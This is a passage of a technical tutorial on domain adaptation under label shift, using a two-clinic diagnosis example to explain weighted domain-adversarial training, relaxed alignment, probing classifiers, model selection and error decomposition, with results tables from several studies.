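If the developer knew that 10% of clinic B's patients were ill, reweighting clinic A's data would be straightforward. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, showed how to estimate this proportion from the errors of an existing classifier. They make three assumptions:

- Images of each class have the same distribution in both domains, so the only change is label shift.
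- Every class in the target domain also occurs in the source domain.
- The classifier's confusion matrix, a table of its predictions against the true classes, is invertible. For two classes, this means that the classifier must predict "ill" at different rates for ill and healthy patients.

Let C_ij be the share of source examples that have true class j and predicted class i, and let μ_i be the share of target examples with predicted class i. The unknown weight w_j is the share of class j in the target divided by its share in the source. Under label shift, a classifier makes each kind of mistake equally often on a given class in both domains. Therefore

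$$\mu_i = \sum_j p_T(\hat y=i|y=j)\,p_T(y=j) = \sum_j p_S(\hat y=i|y=j)\,p_T(y=j) = \sum_j C_{ij}w_j,$$

or Cw = μ in matrix form. The developer can measure C on labelled source data and μ on unlabelled target data, then solve for w.

For the classifier with 90% accuracy on each class, 81% of clinic A's patients are ill with a prediction of "ill", and 9% are ill with a prediction of "healthy". Another 1% are healthy with a prediction of "ill", and the remaining 9% are healthy with a correct prediction. At clinic B, the classifier labels 18% of patients ill. The equation is

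$$\begin{pmatrix}0.81 & 0.01\\ 0.09 & 0.09\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w_{\text{ill}}\\ w_{\text{healthy}}\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.18\\ 0.82\end{pmatrix},$$

and its solution is w_ill = 1/9 and w_healthy = 9. Multiplying by clinic A's proportions gives 0.9 × 1/9 = 10% ill and 0.1 × 9 = 90% healthy, which is correct. Simply counting the predictions would have given 18% ill.

The method works even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate, but a worse classifier gives a noisier estimate. With 100 patients from clinic B and exactly known error rates, the estimated proportion of ill patients has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If the classifier were correct for only 60% of each class, the standard error would be about 25 points. At 50%, the matrix would have no inverse, because the predictions would contain no information about the diagnosis.

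The source data can add even more error. If the developer has 100 patients from clinic A, only 10 of them are healthy, and the developer has to use those 10 to estimate how often the classifier calls healthy people ill. That alone gives the estimate for clinic B a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Lipton and colleagues proved an error bound that reflects the same difficulty, since it grows with the squared size of the weights.

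The estimate also fails if the scanner at clinic B changes the classifier's error rates. Suppose the classifier labels 20% of healthy patients there as ill, instead of 10%. It then labels 27% of all patients as ill. Because the equation still uses the 10% error rate, the extra false positives raise the estimated illness rate to 21%, when the true rate is 10%.

### Generalized label shift

Two makes of scanner are enough to violate ordinary label shift, because images of the same illness then differ. Tachet des Combes and colleagues proposed a weaker assumption, generalized label shift, which applies to the features instead of the images:

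$$p_S(h|y) = p_T(h|y)\quad\text{for every class } y.$$

This is class-conditional invariance between source and target. Features that encode only the diagnosis satisfy it whatever the class proportions are. Features that are identical for every patient also satisfy it, so a useful guarantee must also depend on how well the classifier performs.

They guarantee that, under generalized label shift, the joint error is at most twice the classifier's error rate on its worst source class. This is because the error rate within each class is the same in both domains, so each domain's overall error rate is a weighted average of the same class error rates and cannot exceed the largest of them. The classifier with 10% errors on each class has a joint error of 0.2, exactly the limit. A classifier that calls everyone ill has an error rate of only 10% at clinic A, but its error rate on the healthy class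 is 100%, so its limit is 2, the highest joint error possible. Because the guarantee depends on the worst class, the method gives every class equal weight in the class loss.

The domain loss needs different weights. If generalized label shift holds, the target features have the same distribution as the source features after weighting each source example by w_y. The weighted version of DANN therefore trains its discriminator with

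$$L_d = -\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}\Big[w_{y_i}\ln q(\text{source}|h_i^S) + \ln q(\text{target}|h_i^T)\Big]$$

for batches of s source and s target examples. With weights of 1/9 and 9, clinic A's patients count as 10% ill and 90% healthy, so features that record only the diagnosis leave the discriminator at 50% accuracy. The weighted version of CDAN uses the same loss but gives the discriminator the products of features and predicted probabilities.

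Training updates the weights as follows:

1. Start with every weight equal to 1, as in ordinary DANN or CDAN.
2. During an epoch (one pass through the data), train with the current weights and record the average predictions for each true source class and for the target as a whole.
3. At the end of the epoch, find the weights that minimize the squared difference between Cw and μ, with no negative weights and with target proportions that add up to 1. This is more stable than inverting a noisy matrix.
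4. Average the result equally with the old weights, and repeat.

This is circular, because the estimate is valid only if the features satisfy generalized label shift, and the estimate is used to learn those features. Suppose the encoder has already aligned the clinics with all weights equal to 1, so that 90% of clinic B's patients have the "ill" code. The model makes no errors at clinic A and classifies 90% of clinic B's patients as ill, so the equation gives weights of 1 again. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that, for any set of weights, the estimate returns the same weights once the source error is zero and the weighted features match. They acknowledge that convergence to the true weights is not guaranteed.

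Measuring the confusion matrix on the training images can also make the correction fail. If the network has memorized clinic A's training images but is only 90% accurate on new ones, the matrix shows no errors, so the estimate for clinic B stays at the uncorrected 18% ill. Measuring the matrix on labelled source images held out from training avoids this.

### Results as the proportions become more unequal

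To make the proportions more unequal, Tachet des Combes and colleagues kept only 30% of the source images from the first half of the classes. The table gives target accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs and all the tasks in each dataset. In VisDA, the source images are synthetic and the target images are photographs. The "true weights" column gives results for weighted DANN using the correct class proportions.

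| Dataset | Source images | No adaptation | DANN | Weighted DANN | True weights | CDAN | Weighted CDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | all | 77.2 | 93.2 | 94.9 | 95.3 | 95.7 | 95.9 |
| Digits | reduced | 75.7 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 94.5 | 88.2 | 93.2 |
| VisDA | all | 48.4 | 61.9 | 63.5 | 64.2 | 65.6 | 66.5 |
| VisDA | reduced | 49.0 | 52.9 | 60.2 | 62.1 | 60.2 | 65.8 |
| Office-31 | all | 77.8 | 82.7 | 83.9 | 85.3 | 87.2 | 87.3 |
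| Office-31 | reduced | 75.7 | 76.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 81.6 | 83.9 |
| Office-Home | all | 56.4 | 59.6 | 62.3 | 64.7 | 64.6 | 65.7 |
| Office-Home | reduced | 51.3 | 51.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 | 56.3 | 61.2 |

Weighting improved DANN by 1.2 to 2.7 points on the full datasets and by 5.8 to 9.3 points on the reduced ones, as the theory predicts. In 100 more digit tasks, made from random subsets of the classes, weighted DANN beat DANN every time, and weighted CDAN beat CDAN 94 times. The gains again grew with the divergence between the class proportions. On the reduced digit datasets, almost all of the benefit came from weighting the domain loss, which changes what the discriminator compares. Weighting only this loss with the true proportions raised DANN from 83.2% to 94.4%, while weighting only the class loss raised it to 84.5%.

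Even unweighted DANN did slightly better than no adaptation on every reduced dataset, so these changes in proportions were too mild to make ordinary alignment harmful on average. Tachet des Combes and colleagues also reported the best target accuracies reached during training, to be fair to DANN, whose accuracy declines as training continues. A developer without target labels couldn't tell when to stop training to get those accuracies.

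### Requiring the source only to cover the target

Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, avoid estimating each class proportion. They let the two feature distributions differ, as long as no feature value is much more common in the target than in the source:

$$\frac{p_T(h)}{p_S(h)} \le 1+\beta \quad\text{for every } h.$$

Setting β = 0 gives ordinary alignment. A larger β allows the source to contain many examples that are rare in the target, but every target feature must still occur in the source.

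For features that record only the diagnosis, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, for "ill" and 0.9/0.1, or 9, for "healthy". In the clinic example, β must therefore be at least 8. In general, 1 + β must be at least the largest ratio of a class's target proportion to its source proportion, so the developer needs a rough upper limit on how much any class's proportion could grow.

One way to train with this requirement is to sort each batch of source examples by the discriminator's score for how closely they resemble target examples, then use only the top 1/(1 + β) in the domain loss. With β = 8, that is one in nine. From 100 of clinic A's patients, this could select all 10 healthy patients and about one ill patient, which matches clinic B's proportions. Wu and colleagues found that this sorting worked well, although they had no proof that it would in small batches.

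The method was tested on digits, with all ten in the source and only five in the target. This doubles the proportion of each remaining digit, so β has to be at least 1. The table gives target accuracy in percent for the sorting method.

| Source and target | Digits in target | No adaptation | DANN | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | 0–4 | 74.3 | 50.0 | 71.6 | 81.0 |
| MNIST to USPS | 5–9 | 59.5 | 28.2 | 49.1 | 60.8 |
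| MNIST to USPS | all | 66.7 | 78.5 | 81.0 | 82.0 |
| USPS to MNIST | 0–4 | 69.4 | 57.6 | 68.2 | 83.5 |
| USPS to MNIST | 5–9 | 30.3 | 37.1 | 45.4 | 41.1 |
| USPS to MNIST | all | 49.4 | 81.9 | 78.8 | 75.6 |

DANN was far less accurate than no adaptation in three of the four tests with missing digits. Relaxing the alignment with a β of 4 gave higher accuracy than no adaptation in all four. With the theoretical minimum of 1, accuracy was still below no adaptation in the same three tests, though by much less than with DANN. When all the digits were present, relaxing the alignment helped slightly in one direction and hurt in the other.

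Slack also allows incorrect alignments. Wu and colleagues' upper bound on the target error includes the source error multiplied by 1 + β. If 10 of every 100 patients at clinic A are healthy and a model's only error is to misclassify one of them, its source error is 1%, but it is wrong about a tenth of healthy patients. At the same rate, it makes nine errors per 100 patients at clinic B, where 90 are healthy, so its target error is 9%.

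More seriously, a large β allows an encoder to give clinic B's patients the wrong codes. Suppose again that the images reveal both the diagnosis and the clinic, and that the model makes no errors at clinic A. The table shows what each requirement permits at clinic B if training satisfies it perfectly.

| Requirement | Patients at B with the "ill" code | Possible error rate at B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment (DANN or CDAN) | 90% | 80% to 100% |
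| Alignment within predicted classes, clinics weighted equally | any share | 0% to 100% |
| Weighted alignment with the true proportions | 10% | 0% to 20% |
| Relaxed alignment with β = 8 | 10% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

Relaxed alignment permits the perfect solution, but it also permits an encoder that gives every patient at clinic B the "ill" code. Weighted alignment is much stricter. If 10% of the patients are ill, it requires exactly 10% to have the "ill" code. At worst, every ill patient gets the "healthy" code and an equal number of healthy patients get the "ill" code. This advantage shrinks as the true proportions approach 50%, where an encoder that completely swaps the two classes also satisfies the weighted requirement.

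Wu and colleagues give conditions that rule out the wrong alignments. If every target image is connected to a region shared with the source by a chain of similar target images, all of the same class, then an encoder whose features change only gradually cannot give the image at the far end the wrong features. Their example is a source with small and medium-sized cats and dogs and a target with medium-sized and large ones. Two scanners whose images never look alike would violate the condition, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover completely disjoint domains.

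### A comparison with larger changes in proportions

*RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 adaptation methods on images, text and tables. They started with 56 pairs of source and target domains with similar class proportions, then resampled the target to create 560 pairs whose proportions differed by varying amounts. They trained more than 30,000 models and used only source data to choose when to stop training.

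Most methods beat training on source data alone when the class proportions changed little, but they often did worse under the most severe changes. This was true of both pseudo-label and feature-alignment methods, though Noisy Student, a pseudo-label method, held up on images. The weighted versions of DANN and CDAN did better than the originals but still often fell below training on source data alone. The larger changes in proportions and the choice of stopping point may both explain the contrast with the earlier results. Garg and colleagues found that using target accuracy to decide when to stop training would have added about 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data.

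Two simple corrections helped almost every method. Before each epoch, Garg and colleagues sampled equal numbers from each true class in the source and from each predicted class in the target. After training, they estimated the target's class proportions, using confusion-matrix and related methods on held-out source data, and multiplied the predicted probabilities by those proportions. Together, the corrections often added 2 to 10 points when the proportions changed a lot, and changed results by less than half a point when the proportions stayed the same.

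Sampling equally from the 18patients predicted ill and the 82 predicted healthy raises the true share of ill patients in clinic B's sample from 10% to about 26%, compared with 50% in clinic A's balanced sample. Perfectly aligned features would then have a joint error of at least 0.24, compared with 0.8 for the original data and 0.4 if the developer balanced only clinic A. The correction is partial because half of the "ill" predictions are wrong, but better predictions can improve it.

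The best method depended on the type of data. FixMatch, a pseudo-label method, did best on images when combined with both corrections, and CDAN with both corrections did best on tables. On text, the best method was a model trained only on source data, with its predicted probabilities adjusted afterwards. A developer should therefore try that adjustment before adding any alignment.

### Damage that looks different in each disaster

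The methods that estimate class proportions assume that each class looks the same in both domains, at least in the features. The building-damage study by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, drops this assumption. Their method, PANDA, also works without knowing the share of damaged buildings and without access to the old training images during adaptation. In exchange, someone has to label a small number of damaged buildings in the new disaster. Nobody has to label undamaged ones. (The distributionally robust method by Kim and colleagues, described earlier, also avoids alignment but needs no target labels in one of its versions.)

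PANDA first trains an encoder and a damage classifier on past disasters, then freezes the classifier and adapts only the encoder. For each unlabelled building in the new disaster, it keeps a running average of which class the building's features have most resembled, and uses this as a provisional label. A second classifier, the verifier, learns from these provisional labels and from the known damaged buildings. When the verifier is confident that a building is undamaged, its prediction replaces the provisional label for that training step but doesn't overwrite the stored average. The method can therefore reverse an early mistake. The encoder then learns only from the known damaged buildings and the verifier's confident predictions.

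Wang and colleagues trained on 14 disasters and tested on a tornado, a volcanic eruption and a wildfire, with 400 labelled damaged buildings in each. No tornado appeared in the training data. PANDA's F1 score (the F-measure described earlier) for damaged buildings was 91.7% on the tornado, 82.6% on the eruption and 91.1% on the wildfire. Without adaptation, the scores were between 30% and 41%. TPDS, an adaptation method that uses no target labels, scored 75.9% on the eruption but only 24.3% on the wildfire, below the 41.3% without adaptation.

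Replacing provisional labels with confident "undamaged" predictions mattered much more on the eruption than on the tornado. Without this step, PANDA's score fell from 82.6% to 46.6% on the eruption and from 91.7% to 87.8% on the tornado.

In the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires, the damage rate was 14% in the area burned by the Eaton Fire and 65% in the area burned by the Palisades Fire. With 50 labelled damaged buildings from each area, PANDA scored 93.3% for Eaton and 83.5% for Palisades. Ordinary training on 25 damaged and 25 undamaged buildings from the same fire scored 52.9% and 41.1%, and doubling those labels raised the scores to 84.1% and 81.2%. With 400 labelled buildings, PANDA's Palisades score rose to 92.3%. These results support the claim that PANDA doesn't need the damage rate in advance, but 50 examples may not cover every kind of damage, and Wang and colleagues warn that a model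 may miss patterns absent from the labelled sample.

### Changes that look identical without labels

Class proportions and appearance often change together in medicine as well. Garg and colleagues point out that during the COVID-19 epidemic, the share of positive cases changed at the same time as treatments, patients' ages and the virus. Even an unlimited number of unlabelled images is not always enough to separate such changes.

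Suppose the only useful sign in an image is a shadow. At clinic A, 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones have it. At clinic B, the developer sees a shadow in 18% of all images. At least two explanations fit exactly:

| | Only the proportions changed | Only the appearance changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients at clinic B | 10% | 90% |
| Ill patients with a shadow | 90% | 19% |
| Healthy patients with a shadow | 10% | 9% |
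| All patients with a shadow | 18% | 18% |
| Chance of illness with a shadow | 50% | 95% |
| Chance of illness without a shadow | 1% | 89% |

In the second column, clinic B treats the same mix of patients as clinic A, but its scanner misses most shadows. The images are the same in both cases, but the 82% of patients without a shadow should get opposite diagnoses in the two cases. Solving the confusion-matrix equation would give the first explanation, because the equation assumes that appearance doesn't change.

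Unlabelled images can sometimes show that this assumption is false. If only 5% of clinic B's patients had a shadow, a change in the proportion of ill patients could not fully explain it, since even a clinic with no ill patients would see shadows in 10%. Richer images allow more checks of this kind. But passing these checks doesn't prove the assumption, because clinic B's images are consistent with any assignment of diagnoses.

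A few confirmed cases of illness from clinic B would distinguish the two explanations in the table. Among ten typical ill patients there, about nine would have a shadow under the first explanation and about two under the second. But these cases alone would not determine the clinic's illness rate. If 90% of ill patients at clinic B have a shadow and 18% of all its patients do, the illness rate could be anything from 0% to 20%, depending on how many healthy patients have a shadow.

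## Tuning the invariance and checking the trained model

With most of these repairs, the developer still has to choose an invariance weight γ and check the trained encoder. The discriminator's accuracy is already available from training, but as the two-clinic example showed, it should not be driven down to chance if domain and class depend on each other. When the features record exactly the diagnosis, the discriminator is 90% accurate, with an average loss of 0.469 bits. If its accuracy has fallen to 50%, either the encoder has discarded information about the diagnosis or the discriminator is too weak to find it.

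Aiming for 90% discriminator accuracy is better but still unreliable. Suppose the features record the diagnosis and a faint trace of the scanner that points to the right clinic 70% of the time. The diagnosis gives odds of 9 to 1, which the trace is too weak to overturn, so the best discriminator makes the same guesses as before and stays 90% accurate. Its loss falls only from 0.469 to 0.425 bits. The accuracy to aim for also changes if the images leave doubt about the diagnosis. With a shadow that appears in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, the discriminator would be only 74% accurate on a sound model's features.

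### Testing within each class

A better test is whether the features reveal the clinic once the diagnosis is known. The developer freezes the encoder and trains two new domain classifiers, called probes, one on the features of the ill patients and one on those of the healthy patients. Because 90% of ill patients come from clinic A, a probe that always guessed A would be right for 90% of them. The score should therefore give both clinics equal weight, which puts chance at 50%. The probes score 50% on features that record only the diagnosis or only the shadow, and 70% when the faint scanner trace is added.

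Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, average this score over the classes and subtract chance:

$$\frac1C\sum_{y}\text{acc}(y) - \frac1n,$$

where acc(y) is the best probe's accuracy within class y, C is the number of classes and n the number of domains. Their probe is the same kind of classifier as the class predictor, so the measure ignores domain information that the class predictor couldn't use anyway. They prove that a model with no errors on its training domains has none on a new domain either, provided the features are class-conditionally invariant across all of them. A developer can check that condition only for the domains at hand.

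The probe's score is imprecise when a class has few patients from one clinic. With 100 patients from each clinic, only ten ill patients come from clinic B. Even if cross-validation lets the developer test on all ten, the score of a probe at chance has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The developer can shuffle the clinic labels among the ill patients and retrain the probe to see how high it can score by luck.

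Wrong labels also raise the probe's score. In the earlier example with 5% wrong diagnoses, a probe restricted to patients labelled ill would reach 66% on features that record only the true diagnosis, because many of the patients labelled ill at clinic B are healthy. If a developer raised γ in response, the encoder would be trained to remove information about the diagnosis from its features.

### Why probes mislead

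A probe trained on all the patients can use the diagnosis to predict the clinic. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when it doesn't make the probe more accurate. Their proof covers linear maximum-margin classifiers, which are trained to maximize the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples.

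For instance, suppose one feature measures the scanner, with positive values for clinic A and negative values for clinic B, and another is +1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones. The scanner feature is ±1 for patients with their clinic's common diagnosis and ±2 for the rest. The scanner feature alone identifies every patient's clinic, with a margin of 1. A probe that gives the diagnosis half as much weight as the scanner has a margin of 1.34, because the diagnosis moves patients with the common diagnosis, who were nearest the boundary, further from it. Training therefore produces a probe that uses both features.

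The mixture does damage if the developer deletes whatever the probe uses. One popular method trains a linear probe, removes the direction it uses from the features, and repeats. Kumar and colleagues applied this method to text classifiers that didn't use the unwanted attribute, so ideally nothing should have changed. On a synthetic task, accuracy eventually fell to 50%, and it fell faster when attribute and class were more strongly correlated. Stopping early didn't solve the problem, because the classifier could depend on the attribute more partway through than it had at the start.

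Adversarial training has a related weakness. Kumar and colleagues prove, for linear layers on fixed features and under further assumptions, that the discriminator can be exactly as accurate with an encoder that keeps some of the unwanted attribute as with one that removes it. The encoder that keeps some of the attribute also separates the classes by a wider margin, so training can select it.

They tested adversarial training on pairs of sentences, where the class was whether one sentence contradicts the other and the unwanted attribute was the presence of negation words such as "never". The probe's accuracy levelled off in line with the correlation between attribute and class, as it would for clean features. But the classifier still depended on the negation words. Kumar and colleagues measured this with a spuriousness score,

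$$\left|1 - \frac{\text{accuracy on the rare combinations}}{\text{a clean classifier's accuracy on them}}\right|.$$

If a classifier gets about 60% of the rare combinations right and a clean classifier gets about 90%, the score is 0.33. Adversarial training lowered the score on the sentence pairs, but not to near zero, and did not significantly reduce it on three other datasets. The clean classifier is trained on examples that share a single value of the attribute. In the clinic example, the developer would train it on data from one clinic, after balancing the diagnoses there so that it doesn't lean towards the common one.

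Probes can also recover information that the training discriminator missed. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) predicted the age of mice from gene activity while training an adversary to identify sex, tissue, measuring platform and source dataset. Although the adversary's predictions became less correlated with the truth during training, a newly trained logistic regression still recovered considerable information about these attributes. Its accuracy mostly fell as the adversarial weight rose, but not steadily.

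Paul and colleagues suggest that the adversary's capacity may have been too limited, or that some attributes correlate with age. Limited capacity can't be the whole explanation, because the logistic regression probe is simpler than their adversary. The adversary may also lag behind the encoder, which changes during training. Correlation with age affects the probe too. It pooled all ages, so if some datasets contain older mice, part of what it detected may be age.

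If the labels are right, a high score from a within-class probe is fairly good evidence that the features still contain domain information. A low score is only weak evidence that the information is gone until stronger probes have failed too. Neither score shows whether the class predictor uses the information. Accuracy on the rare combinations of class and domain tests this more directly.

### Choosing the weight without target labels

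Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* that no rule using only source data can choose the best model for every possible target. If two models disagree about some input, a target could consist entirely of that input, with either model's answer as the correct label. A developer therefore has to decide which kinds of change to prepare for.

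The table shows how three encoders for the clinics rank on different measurements, using the 80% shadow. A cell is a combination of clinic and diagnosis.

| Features | Ordinary discriminator | Within-class probe | Accuracy on pooled patients | Lowest accuracy in any cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow and scanner | 100% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Shadow only | 74% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Neither | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

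Pooled validation, the usual rule in DomainBed, selects the γ with the highest accuracy on held-out patients from every source clinic. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that this assumes similar training and test distributions. If the link between clinic and diagnosis will change, the rule tends to select too small a γ, because a model that relies on scanner differences scores higher on the held-out patients, just as a model that relied on colour did in Colored MNIST. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognizing activities from sensor data, reports that most studies in its field use pooled validation.

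Another option is to hold out each source domain in turn. This assumes that the target comes from the same population of domains as the sources. Each trial run trains on one domain fewer than the final model, which can bias the choice of γ. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, networks trained with the CORAL penalty on coloured, rotated digits lost accuracy once the number of source domains grew past a certain point, although the total amount of data stayed the same. From its peak to the run with 17 domains, accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points at a penalty weight of 1 and by 7.9 at a weight of 500. A weight that works with fewer domains may therefore be too large for the final model. With only two clinics, as with the two training domains of Colored MNIST, this rule can't choose γ.

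Holding out domains has not proved reliably better than pooled validation. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, developed a selection rule on two image benchmarks, fixed it, and then tested it on two others. The rule keeps the 16 best of 64 settings by pooled validation, then picks the one with the highest average accuracy on held-out source domains minus the standard deviation across them. It beat pooled validation on 5 of 14 new target domains and lost on the other 9. The average gain was 0.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 1.0. The settings covered learning rates, dropout and similar hyperparameters but no invariance penalty, so the study did not test the rule for choosing γ.

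Zaveri suggests that scores that penalize variation between domains, or depend on the worst domain, are sensitive to noise. Accuracy on a held-out domain can also predict accuracy on the next one poorly. Galstyan and colleagues measured the correlation between models' accuracy on a validation domain and their accuracy on a test domain. On coloured digits, it was 0.98 for the best method and 0.31 for DANN. On Camelyon17, the tissue images from several hospitals, they found essentially no correlation.

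Validating on the rarest cell exposes the scanner shortcut, but the estimate is noisy. With 500 patients per clinic and a fifth set aside, each rare cell has ten validation patients. Suppose 20 values of γ all give models that classify 80% of such patients correctly. If the models' errors were independent, there would be a 90% chance that at least one model got all ten patients in a cell right. Accuracy on the rare cells also can't be the only criterion, because a model that recognized the scanner and always predicted the clinic's less common diagnosis would be perfect on them.

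For the clinics, a reasonable compromise is to average the accuracy over all four cells with equal weight and reject any γ that leaves one cell much less accurate than the others. By this average, the encoders in the table score 50%, 80% and 50%. The average gives little evidence of accuracy on a new scanner, so a held-out domain is still a useful separate check if there are enough domains. The developer also has to choose when to stop training, since target accuracy can fall with longer training, as it did in the earlier digit experiments.

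Choosing γ by the lowest probe score alone would be a mistake, because features that contain no information also get a low score. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem when choosing among saved versions of a network from a single training run. On Office-Home, the version whose predicted probabilities best matched the actual frequencies on the source domains was the one from before training about 95% of the time. They avoid this by first keeping only versions within 0.5 percentage points of the best source accuracy. A developer could likewise shortlist values of γ by cell-balanced accuracy and then take the one with the lowest within-class probe score. But Zaveri's similar two-step rule brought no reliable gain, so this is mainly a safeguard against collapse.

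### When class-conditional alignment goes too far

A large γ isn't safe even when the invariance is conditional on the class. The PACS sweep mentioned earlier, from *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, penalized the distance between domains within each class. The probe in the table also works within each class and chooses among three source styles, so chance is 33.3%.

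| Weight | Distance between domains | Probe accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.055 | 93.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.026 | 92.5% | 89.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 80.1% | 89.2% |
| 1 | 0.021 | 75.5% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 34.6% | 16.1% |

Domain predictability kept falling as the weight rose, but target accuracy peaked at a weight of 0.01 and then collapsed. At a weight of 10, the probe was almost at chance, and the class predictor was barely better than a random guess among seven subjects. With the best model, the probe still identified the style 89.5% of the time. So even within a class, domain predictability should not be pushed to chance without regard for target accuracy.

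The paper attributes the collapse to alignment that removed class information along with domain information. It also proves that under exact class-conditional invariance, adding source domains can't increase the class information that the best features retain. For example, texture might identify a giraffe in photographs and paintings but be missing from sketches.

That trade-off may not be the only cause. As the clinics example showed, ideal training with a class-conditional penalty does not push the encoder to discard class information if the image fully determines the class. An encoder can also reduce a distance by shrinking all its features. The first step in the table looks a little like this, since the distance halved while probe accuracy barely changed. The gain at 0.01 comes from a single diagnostic split of PACS, so it does not show which weight is best for other datasets. As noted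 earlier, AFLAC tolerated large weights better than its marginal version did, but it uses a different penalty.

### Locating the error

A model's total error on a held-out domain doesn't show what to fix, so Galstyan and colleagues divide it into four parts. They first measure the original predictor's error on the training domains. Then, using the same frozen features, they measure three errors on the new domain, first for a predictor fitted to that domain's labels, then for one fitted to all the domains together, and finally for the original predictor. The first part is the training-domain error, and each of the others is the increase from one error to the next.

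In an earlier example, the model made no mistakes at clinic A, but the encoder had aligned the clinics by giving the "ill" code to 90 of every 100 patients at clinic B, including all ten who were ill.

| Class predictor | Tested at | Error | Increase | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | clinic A | 0% | 0 | Underfitting |
| Fitted to clinic B | clinic B | 10% | 10 | Inseparable classes |
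| Fitted to both clinics | clinic B | 80% | 70 | Misalignment |
| Original | clinic B | 80% | 0 | Unsuitable classifier |

Most of the error comes from misalignment, because the "ill" code means illness at clinic A and usually health at clinic B. The 10% attributed to inseparable classes looks small only because few of clinic B's patients are ill. If both diagnoses were weighted equally, the best predictor fitted to clinic B would be wrong 44% of the time. Galstyan and colleagues assume equal class proportions in every domain and warn that unequal proportions can hide a failure. A developer whose proportions are unequal should therefore weight the classes equally throughout.

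They applied the diagnosis to seven training methods, including DANN, CORAL, IRM and standard training. One dataset was a version of Colored MNIST in which each digit has a different colour in each domain. On this dataset, all the methods, even standard training, made the training domains indistinguishable, but the unseen domain remained easy to recognize. The classes were still separable in the unseen domain, so the errors there, usually above 80%, came from misalignment and unsuitable classifiers. The exception was a penalty based on a kernel measure of dependence between features and domain. At a weight near 1, it reduced the error to 9%, the same as on the training domains. At higher weights, the features collapsed and underfitting became the main source of error.

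On Camelyon17, inseparable classes were the largest source of error for the better models, and how distinguishable the domains were did not correlate with error, so more invariance would not have been an obvious remedy. When Galstyan and colleagues froze a network pretrained on ordinary photographs and fitted only the class predictor, error at the test hospital fell from 28.7% to 7.7%. They take this as a reason to keep the features rich and work on the classifier. But the comparison also changed the network and added pretraining, which could explain much of the improvement.

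### From symptom to cause

The checks are best done in this order, since a failure early in the list can make the later results meaningless.

1. Accuracy is low on new examples from the source domains, with every cell weighted equally. If the rare cells alone are poor, go to the next check. Otherwise γ is probably too high or the network has trained too little, and a within-class probe at chance suggests collapsed features.
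2. Pooled accuracy is high, but the rarest cells do badly. The model is probably using the domain as a shortcut, and rebalancing is the first thing to try.
3. The input determines the class, yet the ordinary discriminator scores below the level that the class alone allows. The penalty may be erasing class information, or the discriminator may be too weak. A fresh, stronger probe can help to tell which.
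4. The within-class probe scores well above its shuffled baseline. The features contain extra domain information, or some class labels are wrong. If the rare cells and a held-out domain do well, there is little reason to raise γ.
5. The source domains do well, but a held-out domain does badly. Fit a new class predictor to that domain's labels. If it fails too, the features lack the information needed there. If it works but no shared predictor does, the domains are misaligned. If a shared predictor works, the original classifier is unsuitable, possibly because the class proportions have changed.
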